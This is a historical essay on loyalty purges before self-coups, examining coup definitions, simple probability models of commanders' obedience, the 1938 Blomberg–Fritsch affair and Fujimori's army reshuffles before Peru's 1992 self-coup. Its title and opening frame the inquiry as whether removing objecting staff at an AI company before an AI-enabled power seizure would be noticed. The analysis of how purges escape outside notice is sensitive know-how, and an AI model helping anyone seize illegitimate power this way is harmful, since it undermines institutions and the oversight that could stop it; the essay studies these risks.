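# Loyalty purges before self-coups, and whether the removal of objecting AI staff would be as visible

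## What is a loyalty purge, and why would a leader planning a self-coup need one?

A self-coup is a rapid, illegal move by a sitting leader against other institutions of his own state, usually the legislature or the courts, to keep or extend his power. The Spanish word for it, autogolpe, became widely known after April 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. A leader who does this already holds office, but he needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders that many of them will recognise as illegal. Some leaders have first conducted a loyalty purge, removing the people they expected to refuse. Someone who wanted to seize power using the most capable AI models might likewise need help from staff at the company that builds them, and it is unclear whether outsiders would notice if the likely objectors had left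 first.

### Self-coups and their neighbours

In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight existing datasets with his own research and counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year worldwide. Another 90 incidents nearly met his criteria. For Goldsmith, a self-coup is sudden and illegal, and the leader takes a direct part in it.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define an ordinary coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and they call it successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A self-coup doesn't meet that definition because nobody is trying to unseat the chief executive, so Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) survey other definitions in *Forum: A Coup at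 the Capitol?* and show that one group of scholars also counts attempts to displace the authority of the top level of any branch of government, which includes self-coups. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois developed its dataset from that group's work. The January 2025 version lists 1,094 coup events and labels self-coups as "auto-coups".

The term incumbent takeover is wider still, covering any concentration of power by a sitting leader, including the slow and partly legal kind. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) count 495 of these by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019, and give Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary as a recent example. Self-coups overlap with the fast, illegal end of this category. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that they do not count Bolivian President Evo Morales's 2017 loosening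 of his term limits as a self-coup, because although it damaged democracy, he did it through the legislature and the courts by a constitutional procedure.

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, argues for a narrower definition. He reasons that an ordinary coup cuts a leader's time in office short, so a self-coup, as its opposite, should mean illegally extending that time. This excludes leaders who only grab more power within their terms. By this definition, he finds 83 cases between 1945 and 2023. Goldsmith's wider definition seems more useful for asking who has to obey, since a leader needs soldiers to shut a parliament whether or not he also means to overstay his term.

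### Why orders need hands

A decree that closes a parliament does nothing until people act on it. A minister may have to countersign it. A commander has to order a unit out of barracks, and the unit has to obey. Police or intelligence officers must find and hold the people on the arrest list, and prosecutors and judges must then treat the decree as law. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, names Napoleon III in 1851, Fujimori in 1992 and President Kais Saied of Tunisia in 2021 among the leaders who used their armies this way. He also names attempts that failed when the army refused, in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022.

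A self-coup can depend on civilian officials rather than soldiers or police. Chin and Wright count as a self-coup attempt Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and Vice-President Mike Pence to overturn the result of the 2020 US election. The plan depended on official acts by these people, and Pence refused to reject the result.

The political scientist Aurel Croissant argues, in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), that leaders who stage self-coups often need force or the threat of it. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, goes further, reporting that scholars agree a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security sector. Troops who stay in barracks while the police clear a building give tacit support. Troops can also resist without openly refusing orders, and GIGA reports that some South Korean soldiers stalled on purpose during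 President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt in December 2024.

Most leaders who attempt a self-coup find enough people to carry it out. Chin and Wright record 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups, and most of the failures came when military and party elites defected. Zhu counts 64 successes among 83 cases. These rates do not show that obedience is easy to get, because a leader chooses when to act and presumably holds back when he expects officers to refuse. The leaders who went ahead therefore tended to have reason for confidence, and some had prepared in advance.

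### What makes a purge a loyalty purge

A potential refuser is someone whose cooperation is needed to carry out an illegal order and who seems likely to withhold it. In a loyalty purge, a leader removes, retires or sidelines people because he doubts their obedience, whatever reason he gives in public. This definition depends on the leader's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish at the time. A loyalty purge can also serve purposes other than a self-coup. Hitler was already dictator when he replaced the heads of his armed forces in 1938, so that purge did not prepare a self-coup in the sense used here.

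A related term, coup-proofing, refers to measures a ruler takes to make it harder for the armed forces to overthrow him, such as promoting officers for loyalty (which may mean less able ones) or creating rival forces. One dismissal can both protect a ruler from his army and make the army more willing to act against the legislature, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the other. Grewal finds that the armies that mount their own coups are powerful and politicised, while weaker and apolitical armies tend to go along with a president's. A general who would never overthrow the president may still be willing to close parliament on his orders.

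### What replacing commanders does to the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a self-coup needs five commanders to all obey, and each will do so with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Any one commander would probably obey, but the leader's plan would still fail about five times in six.

If the leader replaces two of the five with men who will obey with probability 0.95, the chance rises to about 0.31. If he replaces all five, it rises to 0.77. Each replacement multiplies the chance by the same factor, about 1.36, so later replacements add more than earlier ones. The first adds 6 percentage points and the fifth adds 20. On this arithmetic, a half-finished purge is a bad choice because it reveals the leader's plan and he will still probably fail.

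This calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that the leader needs all five posts and that the officers decide independently. If any four of the five would do, his chance before any purge is already 0.53, and a leader who can route an order around a doubtful commander may have no reason to dismiss him. Independence is unrealistic because senior officers trained together, talk to each other and watch each other, so they tend to obey or refuse together. In the extreme case, each man's chance of obeying is still 0.7, but all five always act the same way. The chance that all obey is then 0.7 before a purge and 0.95 after a complete one. Assuming independence therefore understates the leader's chances both before and after the purge, and overstates his gain from it, which is 60 percentage points in the first calculation and 25 in this one. Replacing only two men would gain him nothing in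 this case, because the other three would still act together, with a 0.7 chance of obeying.

Another error can run the opposite way. The calculation keeps the three remaining men at 0.7, which assumes that the removal of two colleagues doesn't affect them. Suppose, assuming independence again, that seeing two loyal newcomers raises the other three to 0.8. The chance that all five obey is then 0.46, well above 0.31. If the purge instead alarms or offends them and they drop to 0.6, the chance is 0.19, and the leader has gained almost nothing.

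### What the remaining officers expect of each other

What the others do depends largely on what each expects the rest to do. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducted 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that an ordinary coup is best understood as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose, rather than as a battle won by the stronger force or an election won by the side with more support among the officers. An officer in the middle of a coup wants above all not to end up on the losing side, so he joins whichever side he believes the others are joining. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls the plotters' central task "making a fact," which means convincing senior officers that most of the army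 has already joined the coup, whether or not it has.

The mechanism here is common knowledge, an idea that Singh takes from the game theorist Michael Chwe, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Unlike a private promise of loyalty to the president, a public appointment is common knowledge. When the president gives command of the capital's garrison to a man whom the whole officer corps regards as personally loyal to him, every other commander learns how the garrison will act and can assume that his colleagues have learned it too.

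To see how strong this effect can be, we can replace the five commanders' probabilities with a rule. Each man obeys if he expects at least two of the other four to obey, and otherwise refuses. All five will then obey if they expect obedience and refuse if they expect refusal. Both outcomes are stable, so the leader cannot be sure which he will get. If he replaces two of the commanders with men who will obey regardless, and the other three know it, each of the three can count on two obedient colleagues and will obey. General refusal is no longer stable. Replacing two men has therefore secured the obedience of all five, whereas in the earlier arithmetic the same purge left the leader with less than a one-in-three chance of it.

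Singh wrote about attempts to overthrow a government, but his account seems to extend fairly to self-coups. The review in Australian Outlook notes his finding that coups led from higher ranks succeed more often, and a sitting leader outranks everyone and already controls the normal channels of command. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a difficulty with one of Singh's own cases, the attempted coup in Ghana in 1967. The plotters controlled the messaging and had created plenty of confusion, but they failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The reviewer takes this as a sign that loyalty counted for more than coordination. If so, a leader has more reason to choose his commanders for loyalty, but also reason to worry about ranks that a purge of generals does not reach.

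Singh's book, as a review in War on the Rocks stresses, explains how coups succeed or fail once they have begun, whereas most earlier work was about why they begin. The book therefore gives a reason why a purge would help a leader who has decided on a self-coup, but it doesn't justify inferring from a purge that a leader has made that decision.

Not every leader planning a self-coup needs a purge. Grewal describes how Saied won over Tunisia's long-neglected army with promotions and a seat in the cabinet, and how the army's professional habit of staying out of politics also led it to comply. One Tunisian general told Grewal that refusing the order as unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". An army that sees its duty this way may contain few potential refusers to remove.

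### The forms a purge takes

Leaders have several ways to empty a post, and these differ a good deal in what they show to people outside.

| Form | What outsiders can see | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A name, a date and usually a stated reason | Poor performance, a quarrel over policy, a new leader who wants his own team |
| Early retirement | A departure and a successor; a cluster of them stands out if anyone is counting | Age limits, or room for younger officers |
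| Scandal | A great deal, nearly all of it about the person's conduct | The accusation may be true |
| Transfer | Very little, since the officer keeps his rank and loses only his troops | Routine rotation |
| Change in appointment law | The text of the law, sometimes before anyone has used it | Administrative reform |

A transfer is the easiest form to miss, because an observer has to know which posts command troops near the capital to see why it matters. Anyone can read a new appointment law, like the one Fujimori obtained before his self-coup, but it shows that the leader can choose commanders without showing whom the leader will drop. In all five forms, the choice of successor can reveal more than the departure. GIGA notes that Yoon placed alumni of his own high school in key posts in the army, the police, the prosecution service and the intelligence service, and an outsider can look up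 that connection.

Removing officials through scandal draws more attention than other methods, but nearly all of it falls on the victim, so the public may follow the affair closely without asking who gains from the vacancy. Germany's war minister and the commander-in-chief of its army both lost their posts this way within a few days of each other in early 1938.

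## What happened in the Blomberg–Fritsch affair of 1938, and how good a precedent is it?

Three months before the scandals broke, war minister Werner von Blomberg and army commander Werner von Fritsch had told Hitler that his plans for war were too risky. Historians still dispute how much their objections contributed to their removal, and the answer affects what kind of precedent the affair can be.

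### The objections of November 1937

Hitler met Blomberg and Fritsch at the Reich Chancellery in Berlin on 5 November 1937, together with the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, and the heads of the navy and air force, Erich Raeder and Hermann Göring. As Wright and Stafford point out in *A Blueprint for World War?*, the service chiefs initiated the meeting because a steel shortage was holding back rearmament. Hitler talked about conquest instead. According to his military adjutant's minutes, *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937), he told them that Germany could solve its need for territory only by force, and by 1943–45 at the latest. He said he would attack Czechoslovakia and Austria sooner, perhaps in 1938, if a domestic crisis or a war with another country tied down the French army.

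Blomberg and Fritsch answered that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. They said that France, even while at war with Italy, could put stronger forces on Germany's western border than Germany could. Blomberg added that the German fortifications there were of little value and that the Czech ones had become formidable. Neurath doubted that the Mediterranean war Hitler was counting on would come as soon as Hitler supposed.

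None of the three objected to conquest as such. Fritsch had already ordered a study of how to overcome the Czech fortifications, and he offered to give up his leave. Blomberg went further in December. *Die Blomberg-Fritsch-Krise* (Hermann, 2011) describes how he rewrote the plan for attacking Czechoslovakia so that Germany could strike before its forces were fully ready if Britain stayed neutral and Italy tied France down. He had turned the ideas he criticised in November into a written order. On this record he had doubts but complied, so it is hard to call him a potential refuser.

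### Two scandals in eleven days

Blomberg, a widower of 59, married Margreth Gruhn, who was 35 years younger, on 12 January 1938. Hitler and Göring were the witnesses. On 21 January an old police file on Gruhn reached the head of the Berlin police, who passed it to Göring. Hitler learned of it on the evening of the 24th. Gruhn had posed for pornographic photographs in 1931, and the police had kept her on their register of prostitutes for years. The marriage broke the rules on whom officers could marry. Blomberg stayed with her and resigned on 26 or 27 January.

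Fritsch was a possible successor, but there was a file on him too. Otto Schmidt, a blackmailer with a criminal record, had told the police, probably in 1936, that he had seen Fritsch having sex with a man, which was a crime under Paragraph 175 of the penal code. Hitler heard about the accusation that summer and ordered the file destroyed. Reinhard Heydrich, a senior police chief under Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS (the Nazi party's armed force), had the papers put in a safe instead. By the morning of 25 January 1938, Hitler had a reconstructed file in front of him.

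Hossbach warned Fritsch the same evening, and Hitler dismissed Hossbach for it three days later. On 26 January Hitler brought Schmidt to the Chancellery, where Schmidt identified Fritsch as the man he had blackmailed. Fritsch gave his word of honour that the story was false. The Gestapo questioned Fritsch for hours without getting a confession.

In his own account of his troubles, written on 1 February, Fritsch recalled that he had been given command of the army in 1934 against the wishes of both Hitler and Blomberg, under strong pressure from President Hindenburg (Fritsch, 1949, *Werner von Fritsch Reflects on the Relationship between the SS and the Wehrmacht*). He thought it right that the army should have a National Socialist basis, but he had tried to keep party politics out of it, and he called the SS's growing armed units living proof of mistrust towards the army. Two days later Hitler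 made him resign, before any court had heard the case.

### The decree of 4 February

Hitler abolished the War Ministry and took direct command of the armed forces by a decree of 4 February 1938. General Wilhelm Keitel became head of a new high command, the Oberkommando der Wehrmacht (OKW), but had no authority of his own to give orders to the army, navy or air force. Hitler told his cabinet the next day that he wanted no authority between himself and the armed forces. He gave command of the army to Walther von Brauchitsch, whom Keitel had recommended. Göring had wanted to be war minister, but Hitler made him a field marshal instead.

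The changes also reached the civilian ministries. Joachim von Ribbentrop replaced Neurath as foreign minister, and Neurath became president of a Secret Cabinet Council that never formally met. Hitler also announced Walther Funk as economics minister, a choice he had made the previous November.

Accounts differ on how many officers were affected. *Werner von Blomberg, Hermann Göring, Werner von Fritsch, and Adolf Hitler*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives sixty senior officers dismissed or transferred. The often repeated split into 16 who resigned and 44 who moved appears in the editors' introduction to Fritsch's note. Hermann, following earlier historians, counts 16 generals and 51 other officers affected in some way, 67 in all, and says that six army generals were retired that day besides Blomberg and Fritsch. The figure of 16 may therefore be the number of generals affected,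 not the number of officers retired. The introduction also wrongly places the regime's last cabinet meeting on 4 February, although the cabinet met on the 5th and several times in the later war years. "About sixty dismissed or transferred" is a reasonable round number, but the split between resignations and transfers is uncertain.

### What Germans and foreigners learned

German newspapers announced that Blomberg and Fritsch had left at their own request for health reasons. The regime's press office had supplied a headline saying so. Fritsch had suggested the excuse himself, writing to Hitler on 26 January that it would be best to report him sick. The press office also told editors to stress that the changes made the leadership younger, though Fritsch's successor, Brauchitsch, was only 14 months younger than he was.

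Foreign papers had begun to speculate before the decree. By 31 January their comments worried Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who pressed Hitler day after day to decide before they found out what was really happening. On 5 February, according to Grant's essay on the affair, the Manchester Guardian reported in a headline beginning "Hitler's sweep" that he had taken charge of the army and foreign affairs. Time called it the gravest crisis since June 1934, when Hitler ordered the killing of the leaders of the SA, the Nazi party's militia. It reported that Nazi radicals had now secured the removal of conservatives.

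The decree was public, and an attentive foreigner could therefore learn within days who had gone, who had replaced them, and that Hitler now commanded the forces directly. The November conference was secret, so nobody outside could connect the dismissed men with a quarrel over when to start a war. German troops entered Austria on 12 March, five weeks after the decree.

Even Goebbels, who saw Hitler almost daily, seems not to have recognised that the affair had increased Hitler's power. In his diary, on which Hermann bases much of her account, he described it as a disaster that had befallen Hitler. Hitler told him little, so he learned most of what he knew from Berlin's police chief and one of Hitler's adjutants.

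### The acquittal, and what the officers did

Because the army leadership objected, Fritsch at least got a hearing before a special military court, with Göring presiding. The court's investigators found the man Schmidt had really blackmailed, a retired cavalry captain named Achim von Frisch, and the Gestapo then arrested him. The president of Germany's highest military court told Hitler about the mix-up and asked him to drop the case, but Hitler let the trial go ahead. After talking with Hitler, Goebbels noted that the trial was going "very badly", which suggests that both men wanted a conviction.

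Göring got Schmidt to retract, and the court found Fritsch innocent on 18 March, six days after the army had marched into Austria to cheering crowds (Merglen 1996, reviewing *Der Sturz der Generäle*). On 1 April the press reported that Hitler had congratulated Fritsch on his recovery, but Fritsch did not get his command back. In August he became honorary colonel of an artillery regiment, and he died while with the regiment outside Warsaw in September 1939.

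Fritsch's colleagues did not act together on his behalf. Fritsch wanted to challenge Himmler to a duel but never sent the letter. When asked about joining countermeasures, Raeder reportedly answered that this was the army's problem. Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff, had spoken up for Fritsch in late January and kept his post after the purge. That summer he tried to persuade the senior generals to join in resisting an attack on Czechoslovakia, if necessary by resigning. Brauchitsch would not lead the protest, and Beck resigned alone in August. His successor, Franz Halder, joined a small group that planned to arrest Hitler if he gave the order to attack. The Munich agreement in September gave Hitler the Czech border regions without a war, and the plotters dropped their plan.

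### A plan to remove sceptics, or a scandal put to use?

Harold Deutsch's *Hitler and His Generals* (1974) represents the older reading, arguing that Hitler removed the main obstacles to a policy of unlimited aggression. The book starts from the objections of November 1937 and gives Göring and the Gestapo a large part in the intrigue. Its publisher describes it as the story of a "virtual coup d'etat". German History in Documents and Images takes the same view, calling the marriage and the accusation pretexts for removing conservative sceptics.

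Karl-Heinz Janssen and Fritz Tobias rejected this in *Der Sturz der Generäle* ("The Fall of the Generals") in 1994, arguing that a trivial morals affair and a police blunder brought the two men down. In the account Merglen summarises, the photographs of Blomberg's wife reminded Hitler of the old charge against Fritsch. Hitler had scorned the charge in 1936 but now wanted it checked so that nothing would surprise him again. He then announced a major reshuffle to disguise the embarrassment, and used it to concentrate power. According to Diesener, in *Buchbesprechungen*, Janssen and Tobias also hold that Hitler did not need to remove these generals, because they were loyal and could count as reliable National Socialists. Diesener finds the explanation plausible overall, but notes that documents seldom record unspoken motives and tactical tricks.

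There is good evidence that Hitler improvised. By Hossbach's account, when Fritsch first denied the charge, Hitler said that in that case all was well and Fritsch could become minister. Blomberg, as he was leaving office, suggested that Hitler take command himself, and Goebbels proposed much the same. Hitler told Keitel on 27 January that he would take command, three days after seeing the file on Blomberg's wife. Hermann finds nothing in Goebbels's diary to suggest that Hitler had this in mind before 1938. After talking to Hitler on 31 January, Goebbels recorded that the purpose of a large reshuffle was to cover the affair in fog.

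The scandal theory is much weaker for Fritsch than for Blomberg. The police had photographs and a confession from Blomberg's wife, while the case against Fritsch rested on one criminal's word. Hitler had also ignored accusations of homosexuality when it suited him. He knew by 1932 at the latest that Ernst Röhm, head of the SA, was homosexual, and kept him until they fell out over other matters in 1934. When similar accusations against Funk reached him in March 1937, he forbade any investigation. He then announced Funk's appointment on the same day as Fritsch's departure, while the rumours about Funk were still fresh, which counts against Janssen and Tobias's view that the Blomberg shock had made him less tolerant.

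Part of the dispute is over when the Gestapo investigated Frisch. A Gestapo inspector testified at the trial that he had visited Frisch's flat and checked his bank withdrawals on 15 January, ten days before Hitler confronted anyone with the accusation. If he was right, the Gestapo had reason to know it had the wrong man when it let the case go forward. Janssen and Tobias think the inspector confused the date or misheard the question. Hermann finds this unlikely in a witness under oath, and points out that Himmler had a motive to let the case proceed, since Fritsch had resisted the expansion of the armed SS. The testimony doesn't show whether Hitler knew.

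The two cases seem best judged separately. Blomberg fell because of his marriage, and Hitler would probably have kept him otherwise. Hitler preferred to be rid of Fritsch and used the accusation to remove him. Fritsch's remarks on 5 November may be why Hitler wanted him gone, but this is unproven. Hitler had complained of timid officers since the army's nervousness over the reoccupation of the Rhineland in March 1936, and Hermann gives more weight to Hitler's general distrust of the army's politics. She adds that a major phase of rearmament was due to end in March 1938, which made Fritsch easier to spare than in 1936.

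### How far the precedent carries

The affair was neither a self-coup nor preparation for one. The Reichstag had given Hitler's government the power to make laws in March 1933, and he had taken over the president's powers in August 1934, after which every soldier swore obedience to him personally. No parliament or court remained for loyal officers to help him close. Janssen and Tobias even deny that he took anything from the army in 1938, because as head of state he was already its supreme commander. Hermann replies that this position was nominal and that a 1935 law had given actual command to the war minister. Hitler himself told Goebbels on 5 February that he was now in the same position with the armed forces as he had been with the people in early 1933, and still had to win his position. The purge can fairly be described as Hitler's capture of the last semi-independent institution in a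 state he otherwise already ruled.

The case is limited evidence about refusal, because nobody asked Blomberg or Fritsch to send troops against their own legislature. They faced a possible order to attack a foreign country, which they thought unwise but were helping to plan. We don't know whether either would have refused, so we can't say that removing them secured the army's obedience. Beck's protest failed without the support of the army's commander, whom Hitler had just chosen. This hints that the removals mattered, but Fritsch might also have declined to support the protest.

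Hitler also ran little political risk by purging his generals, since the press office wrote Germany's headlines. An elected president who dismisses his generals faces opponents in parliament and a press that can ask why, and he may reveal his plans before he is ready to act. A false medical excuse for a purge would presumably be harder to sustain in a country with free newspapers, though the foreign papers, which were free, did not get the full story either.

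The affair is a better precedent for the method of a purge than for its circumstances. Hitler needed no long preparation, because a vacancy he had probably not planned let him create others, and he finished in eleven days. Evidence that he had no plan in December would therefore have been poor reassurance in February. He also gained by abolishing a post, which would not show up in a count of loyal appointees. In the earlier example, where five commanders each obey with probability 0.7, removing one post from the chain raises the chance that all obey from 0.17 to 0.24, even though the remaining officers are no more willing.

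Hitler chose his targets poorly. He removed a minister who had always given way in the end and kept Beck, who came closest to organising a collective refusal. He could not reliably tell what his officers intended, and an outsider trying to infer his plans from the names of those removed would have had even less information. Comparing Fritsch with Funk would have been more revealing, because both faced the same kind of accusation, but Fritsch lost his post and Funk was given a ministry. Foreign correspondents could not make this comparison in February 1938 because the official story was that Fritsch was ill.

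## How did Fujimori secure the army before Peru's self-coup of April 1992?

Fujimori had less freedom than Hitler to rearrange his high command, because his supporters were a minority in both chambers of Peru's Congress and Lima had newspapers and magazines that he did not control. Over the twenty months from his inauguration on 28 July 1990 to the self-coup of 5 April 1992, he replaced the armed forces' top commanders and changed the law on who could hold those posts and for how long.

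### A president without a party

Few Peruvians had heard of Fujimori, a former university rector, before the 1990 election. His party, Cambio 90, was only months old, and Palmer (1992) describes it in *Perú 1992* as more a weak and shifting coalition than a real political organisation. Gonzales (2007) argues in *Para garantizar a la autocracia* that the army became indispensable to Fujimori because he had neither a party nor a social movement to support him.

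The army had reasons to want a patron. It had been fighting Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, since 1982. Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru* describes it as demoralised and short of money by 1990, when a Peruvian general earned a quarter of what a Chilean one did. In *El Cuento del Golpe*, a 1996 column in the Lima magazine Caretas, Rospigliosi writes that many officers also thought Congress, the courts and the press were hindering the war.

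Fujimori dealt with the officers through Vladimiro Montesinos, a former captain whom the army had expelled in 1976. Montesinos then practised law, and his clients included several known drug traffickers. Mauceri notes that Montesinos attended every meeting on defence although he held no formal position. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República later tried Fujimori for killings and forced disappearances. It found, in *Las Fuerzas Armadas y el gobierno de Alberto Fujimori Fujimori*, that he had made Montesinos his intermediary with the armed forces and that Montesinos ran the National Intelligence Service (SIN) in practice.

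### Replacing the generals

Rospigliosi gives the fullest account of the purge, but he openly opposed the government. He ended his 1996 column by writing that Montesinos and the army commander would stay in power until somebody threw them out. Other sources support some parts of his account much better than the rest.

According to Rospigliosi's *Montesinos y las Fuerzas Armadas* (2000), the changes began on inauguration day, when Montesinos waited at the defence ministry with a folder of resolutions. Rospigliosi heard this from an officer who saw it. One resolution dismissed Admiral Alfonso Panizo as commander of the navy and head of the joint command, the body above the three armed services. The same day, General Jaime Salinas Sedó lost command of the army's Second Military Region, which included Lima. Mauceri also records that Fujimori retired the navy's commander and other hostile officers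 in his first year. Within weeks of taking office, Mauceri adds, Fujimori had removed his predecessor's appointees from the police command and the interior ministry. New presidents often want their own people in such posts, so this first round would have been weak evidence of anything worse.

Rospigliosi writes that in November 1990 Montesinos fabricated an accusation against General Juan Fernández Dávila, who was due to command the army the following year, and leaked it to the press. The government retired Fernández Dávila and gave the command to General Pedro Villanueva, whom Rospigliosi calls weak. The claim of fabrication rests on Rospigliosi's word. However, the Corte Suprema heard evidence from a General Fernández Dávila Carnero who headed the joint command's intelligence division in the second half of 1991. If he was the same man, he cannot have retired in 1990, but he may have been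 another general with the same surname.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coup Attempt Foiled, Peru Officials Say*, until late 1992 the rules allowed the removal of officers only at retirement age or for misconduct. A president who wanted to remove a general before retirement age therefore had a motive to find misconduct. The charge against Fritsch similarly gave Hitler grounds he would otherwise have lacked. Peru's rules must have left other routes open too, since three generals were removed at the same time a year later.

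General Nicolás de Bari Hermoza Ríos replaced Villanueva as army commander on 19 December 1991. Army commanders seem to have changed at the end of each year, so Villanueva probably left only a couple of weeks early. The choice of successor mattered much more than the timing. Rospigliosi says Hermoza was already part of the plot to close Congress. The judges found that Hermoza had already held one post his seniority did not entitle him to, as the army's chief of staff during 1991.

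According to Rospigliosi, Hermoza's first act was to retire Salinas Sedó, Luis Palomino and José Pastor Vives. He calls them institutionalists, meaning officers who put the army's rules and constitutional role above the wishes of a particular government. Under the normal order of promotion, Palomino would have commanded the army in 1993, with Salinas Sedó as his chief of staff. The Los Angeles Times described all three as retired by November 1992, which is consistent with Rospigliosi's account, but it gave neither a date nor a reason. The posts and dates in his account are therefore fairly reliable from December 1991 onwards, but his claim that the whole sequence served one plan from the beginning is much less reliable.

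### What the decrees of November 1991 changed

Congress had temporarily given Fujimori the power to make laws by decree. On 12 November 1991, five weeks before he promoted Hermoza, he used it to issue three decrees that reorganised the armed forces and the intelligence services, which changed how much the promotion mattered.

The commanders of the army, navy and air force had taken turns heading the joint command for one year each, extendable only in wartime. Decree 743 let the president choose any of the three and keep him there without a time limit. Decree 752 required officers to retire at an age limit or after 35 years of service, but exempted the three service commanders while they held their posts. Together, the decrees let the president keep a commander who suited him indefinitely, so Palomino's turn might never have come even if he had stayed in the service.

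The new powers of the head of the joint command seem to have mattered more to the self-coup than his unlimited term. The term probably made no difference to who held the post on 5 April 1992. An admiral had held it in 1990 and an air force general in 1991, so if the services took strict turns, the army was due in 1992 anyway. General Velarde Ramírez, the air force commander who held the post in 1991, testified that the three commanders had shared command and worked by agreement, and that the head only issued instructions on behalf of the other two. Decree 743 gave the head sole responsibility and put him in charge of a new operational command for the war inside the country. From 1 January 1992 Hermoza held both of these posts as well as command of the army, and another general testified that he took every decision without needing anyone's consent.

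The earlier example, in which each officer obeys with probability 0.7, gives a rough idea of the effect. An order that needs the agreement of three such commanders goes through about a third of the time (0.7^3 is 0.34). An order that needs only one goes through 70 per cent of the time, and more often if the president has picked that commander for loyalty.

Hermoza's new position also gave him direct control of troops near the capital. Peru's Supreme Court found that both the Second Military Region and the army's special forces division took operational orders directly from the head of the joint command. The general who commanded the Lima region in 1992 testified that Hermoza could give orders directly to the special forces commander. Hermoza could therefore have bypassed the regional commander if he had refused to cooperate.

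Decree 746 moved the coordination of military intelligence from a division of the joint command to the SIN, which Montesinos already ran in practice. General Rodolfo Robles, who commanded the Third Military Region in southern Peru in 1992, testified that the decree put every intelligence body in the armed forces under the SIN. Fujimori would depend on intelligence reports to know which officers might refuse an order, and these would then reach him through Montesinos.

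Fujimori told the court that he introduced the new rules on command because the war on Shining Path needed continuity, and a post filled by seniority for a single year did not allow effective work. He said he kept Hermoza so long because Hermoza was efficient. The problem with short commands was real. Mauceri, who is no defender of Fujimori, describes how the army moved its regional and emergency-zone commanders every year so that none could build a local power base. As a result, officers could not learn from experience in the field, and in many regions the strategy changed with the commander.

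This explanation accounts for some of what Fujimori did, since longer terms at the top would have helped to keep one strategy in place. But continuity did not require him to promote Hermoza over more senior officers or to retire the generals behind him. Hermoza also stayed until August 1998, almost six years after the capture of Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, when the argument for continuity was much weaker. Probably the reform met a military need and Fujimori also valued the control it gave him.

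### What Congress struck down

The three decrees were among about 120 that Fujimori issued in late 1991, most of which concerned the economy. Others would have let the armed forces restrict journalists, confiscate property on grounds of national security and try terrorist suspects in special military courts. They would also have spared soldiers from civilian trial for human rights violations. Politicians from most parties objected to these security measures.

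On 5 December 1991, Congress voted to repeal ten decrees outright, including Decree 746. Fujimori sent the law back with objections, but both chambers passed it again, and the official gazette, El Peruano, published it on 10 February 1992 as *Ley N° 25400* (1992). Sources differ on how much Congress overturned overall. Mauceri writes that it had overturned most of the security decrees by early February, while *Peru's Fujimori*, a Christian Science Monitor commentary from the weeks after the self-coup, counts four laws on the insurgency overturned and twelve modified.

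The repeal law does not touch 743 or 752. Congress may have amended them in another law, but by then Hermoza had taken over the joint command, and he kept it. This suggests that legislators fought hardest over what soldiers could do to citizens and largely let the rules on military command stand. That is understandable, because a longer term for a general sounds administrative and is less immediately alarming than a power to confiscate property.

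Congress's repeal of Decree 746 achieved little, because Montesinos had not waited for the decree before acting. The judges found that the SIN had been bypassing the proper intelligence channels since January 1991, ten months before any decree allowed it to. In June 1991 Fujimori announced that the SIN was responsible for finding and detaining insurgent leaders, though it had no legal basis for that role. After the self-coup he restored the security decrees that Congress had overturned.

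In his inaugural speech as head of the joint command, Hermoza declared that the armed forces as an institution endorsed every one of Fujimori's decrees. The 1979 constitution barred officers from taking political positions, and Mauceri calls such an endorsement unprecedented. A few members of Congress suggested summoning Hermoza to explain himself, but little else happened. Other officers could see from the speech that their new commander publicly supported Fujimori, and from the mild reaction that he had suffered little for it.

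### Why Fujimori wanted Congress gone

A secure army made the self-coup possible, but scholars mostly attribute the motive to other factors. Palmer treats the coup as a calculated move against APRA, the largest opposition party, and its leader Alan García, Fujimori's predecessor as president. A supreme court that García had largely appointed had cleared him of corruption charges, and he was building a campaign for the 1995 election. APRA had the biggest bloc in Congress and many sympathisers among the judges. Between January and March 1992, courts also released more than 200 convicted guerrillas early, most of whom, according to Palmer, rejoined the insurgents.

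Palmer adds that the consequences looked bearable. Peru had secured a two-billion-dollar package from foreign lenders in September 1991, and American aid was too small for its loss to hurt much. Fujimori also counted, correctly, on public anger at politicians, and his support was between 70 and 83 per cent in polls from the first three weeks after the coup.

Mauceri (1997), in *Return of the caudillo*, puts more weight on economic reform. Fujimori governed with a coalition of officers, technocrats, business leaders and international lenders who wanted a stronger state and freer markets, and Congress's rejection of the decrees was the project's first serious setback. But Mauceri concedes that the precise reasons for the coup remain unclear, since Congress had passed almost all of Fujimori's programme in his first two years.

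Shortly before the self-coup, Fujimori's wife, Susana Higuchi, accused his relatives of profiting from clothes that Japan had donated for the poor, and Congress was preparing to investigate. Rospigliosi says the plotters had planned to act in June and brought the date forward because of this. Palmer mentions the charge but considers it a minor concern.

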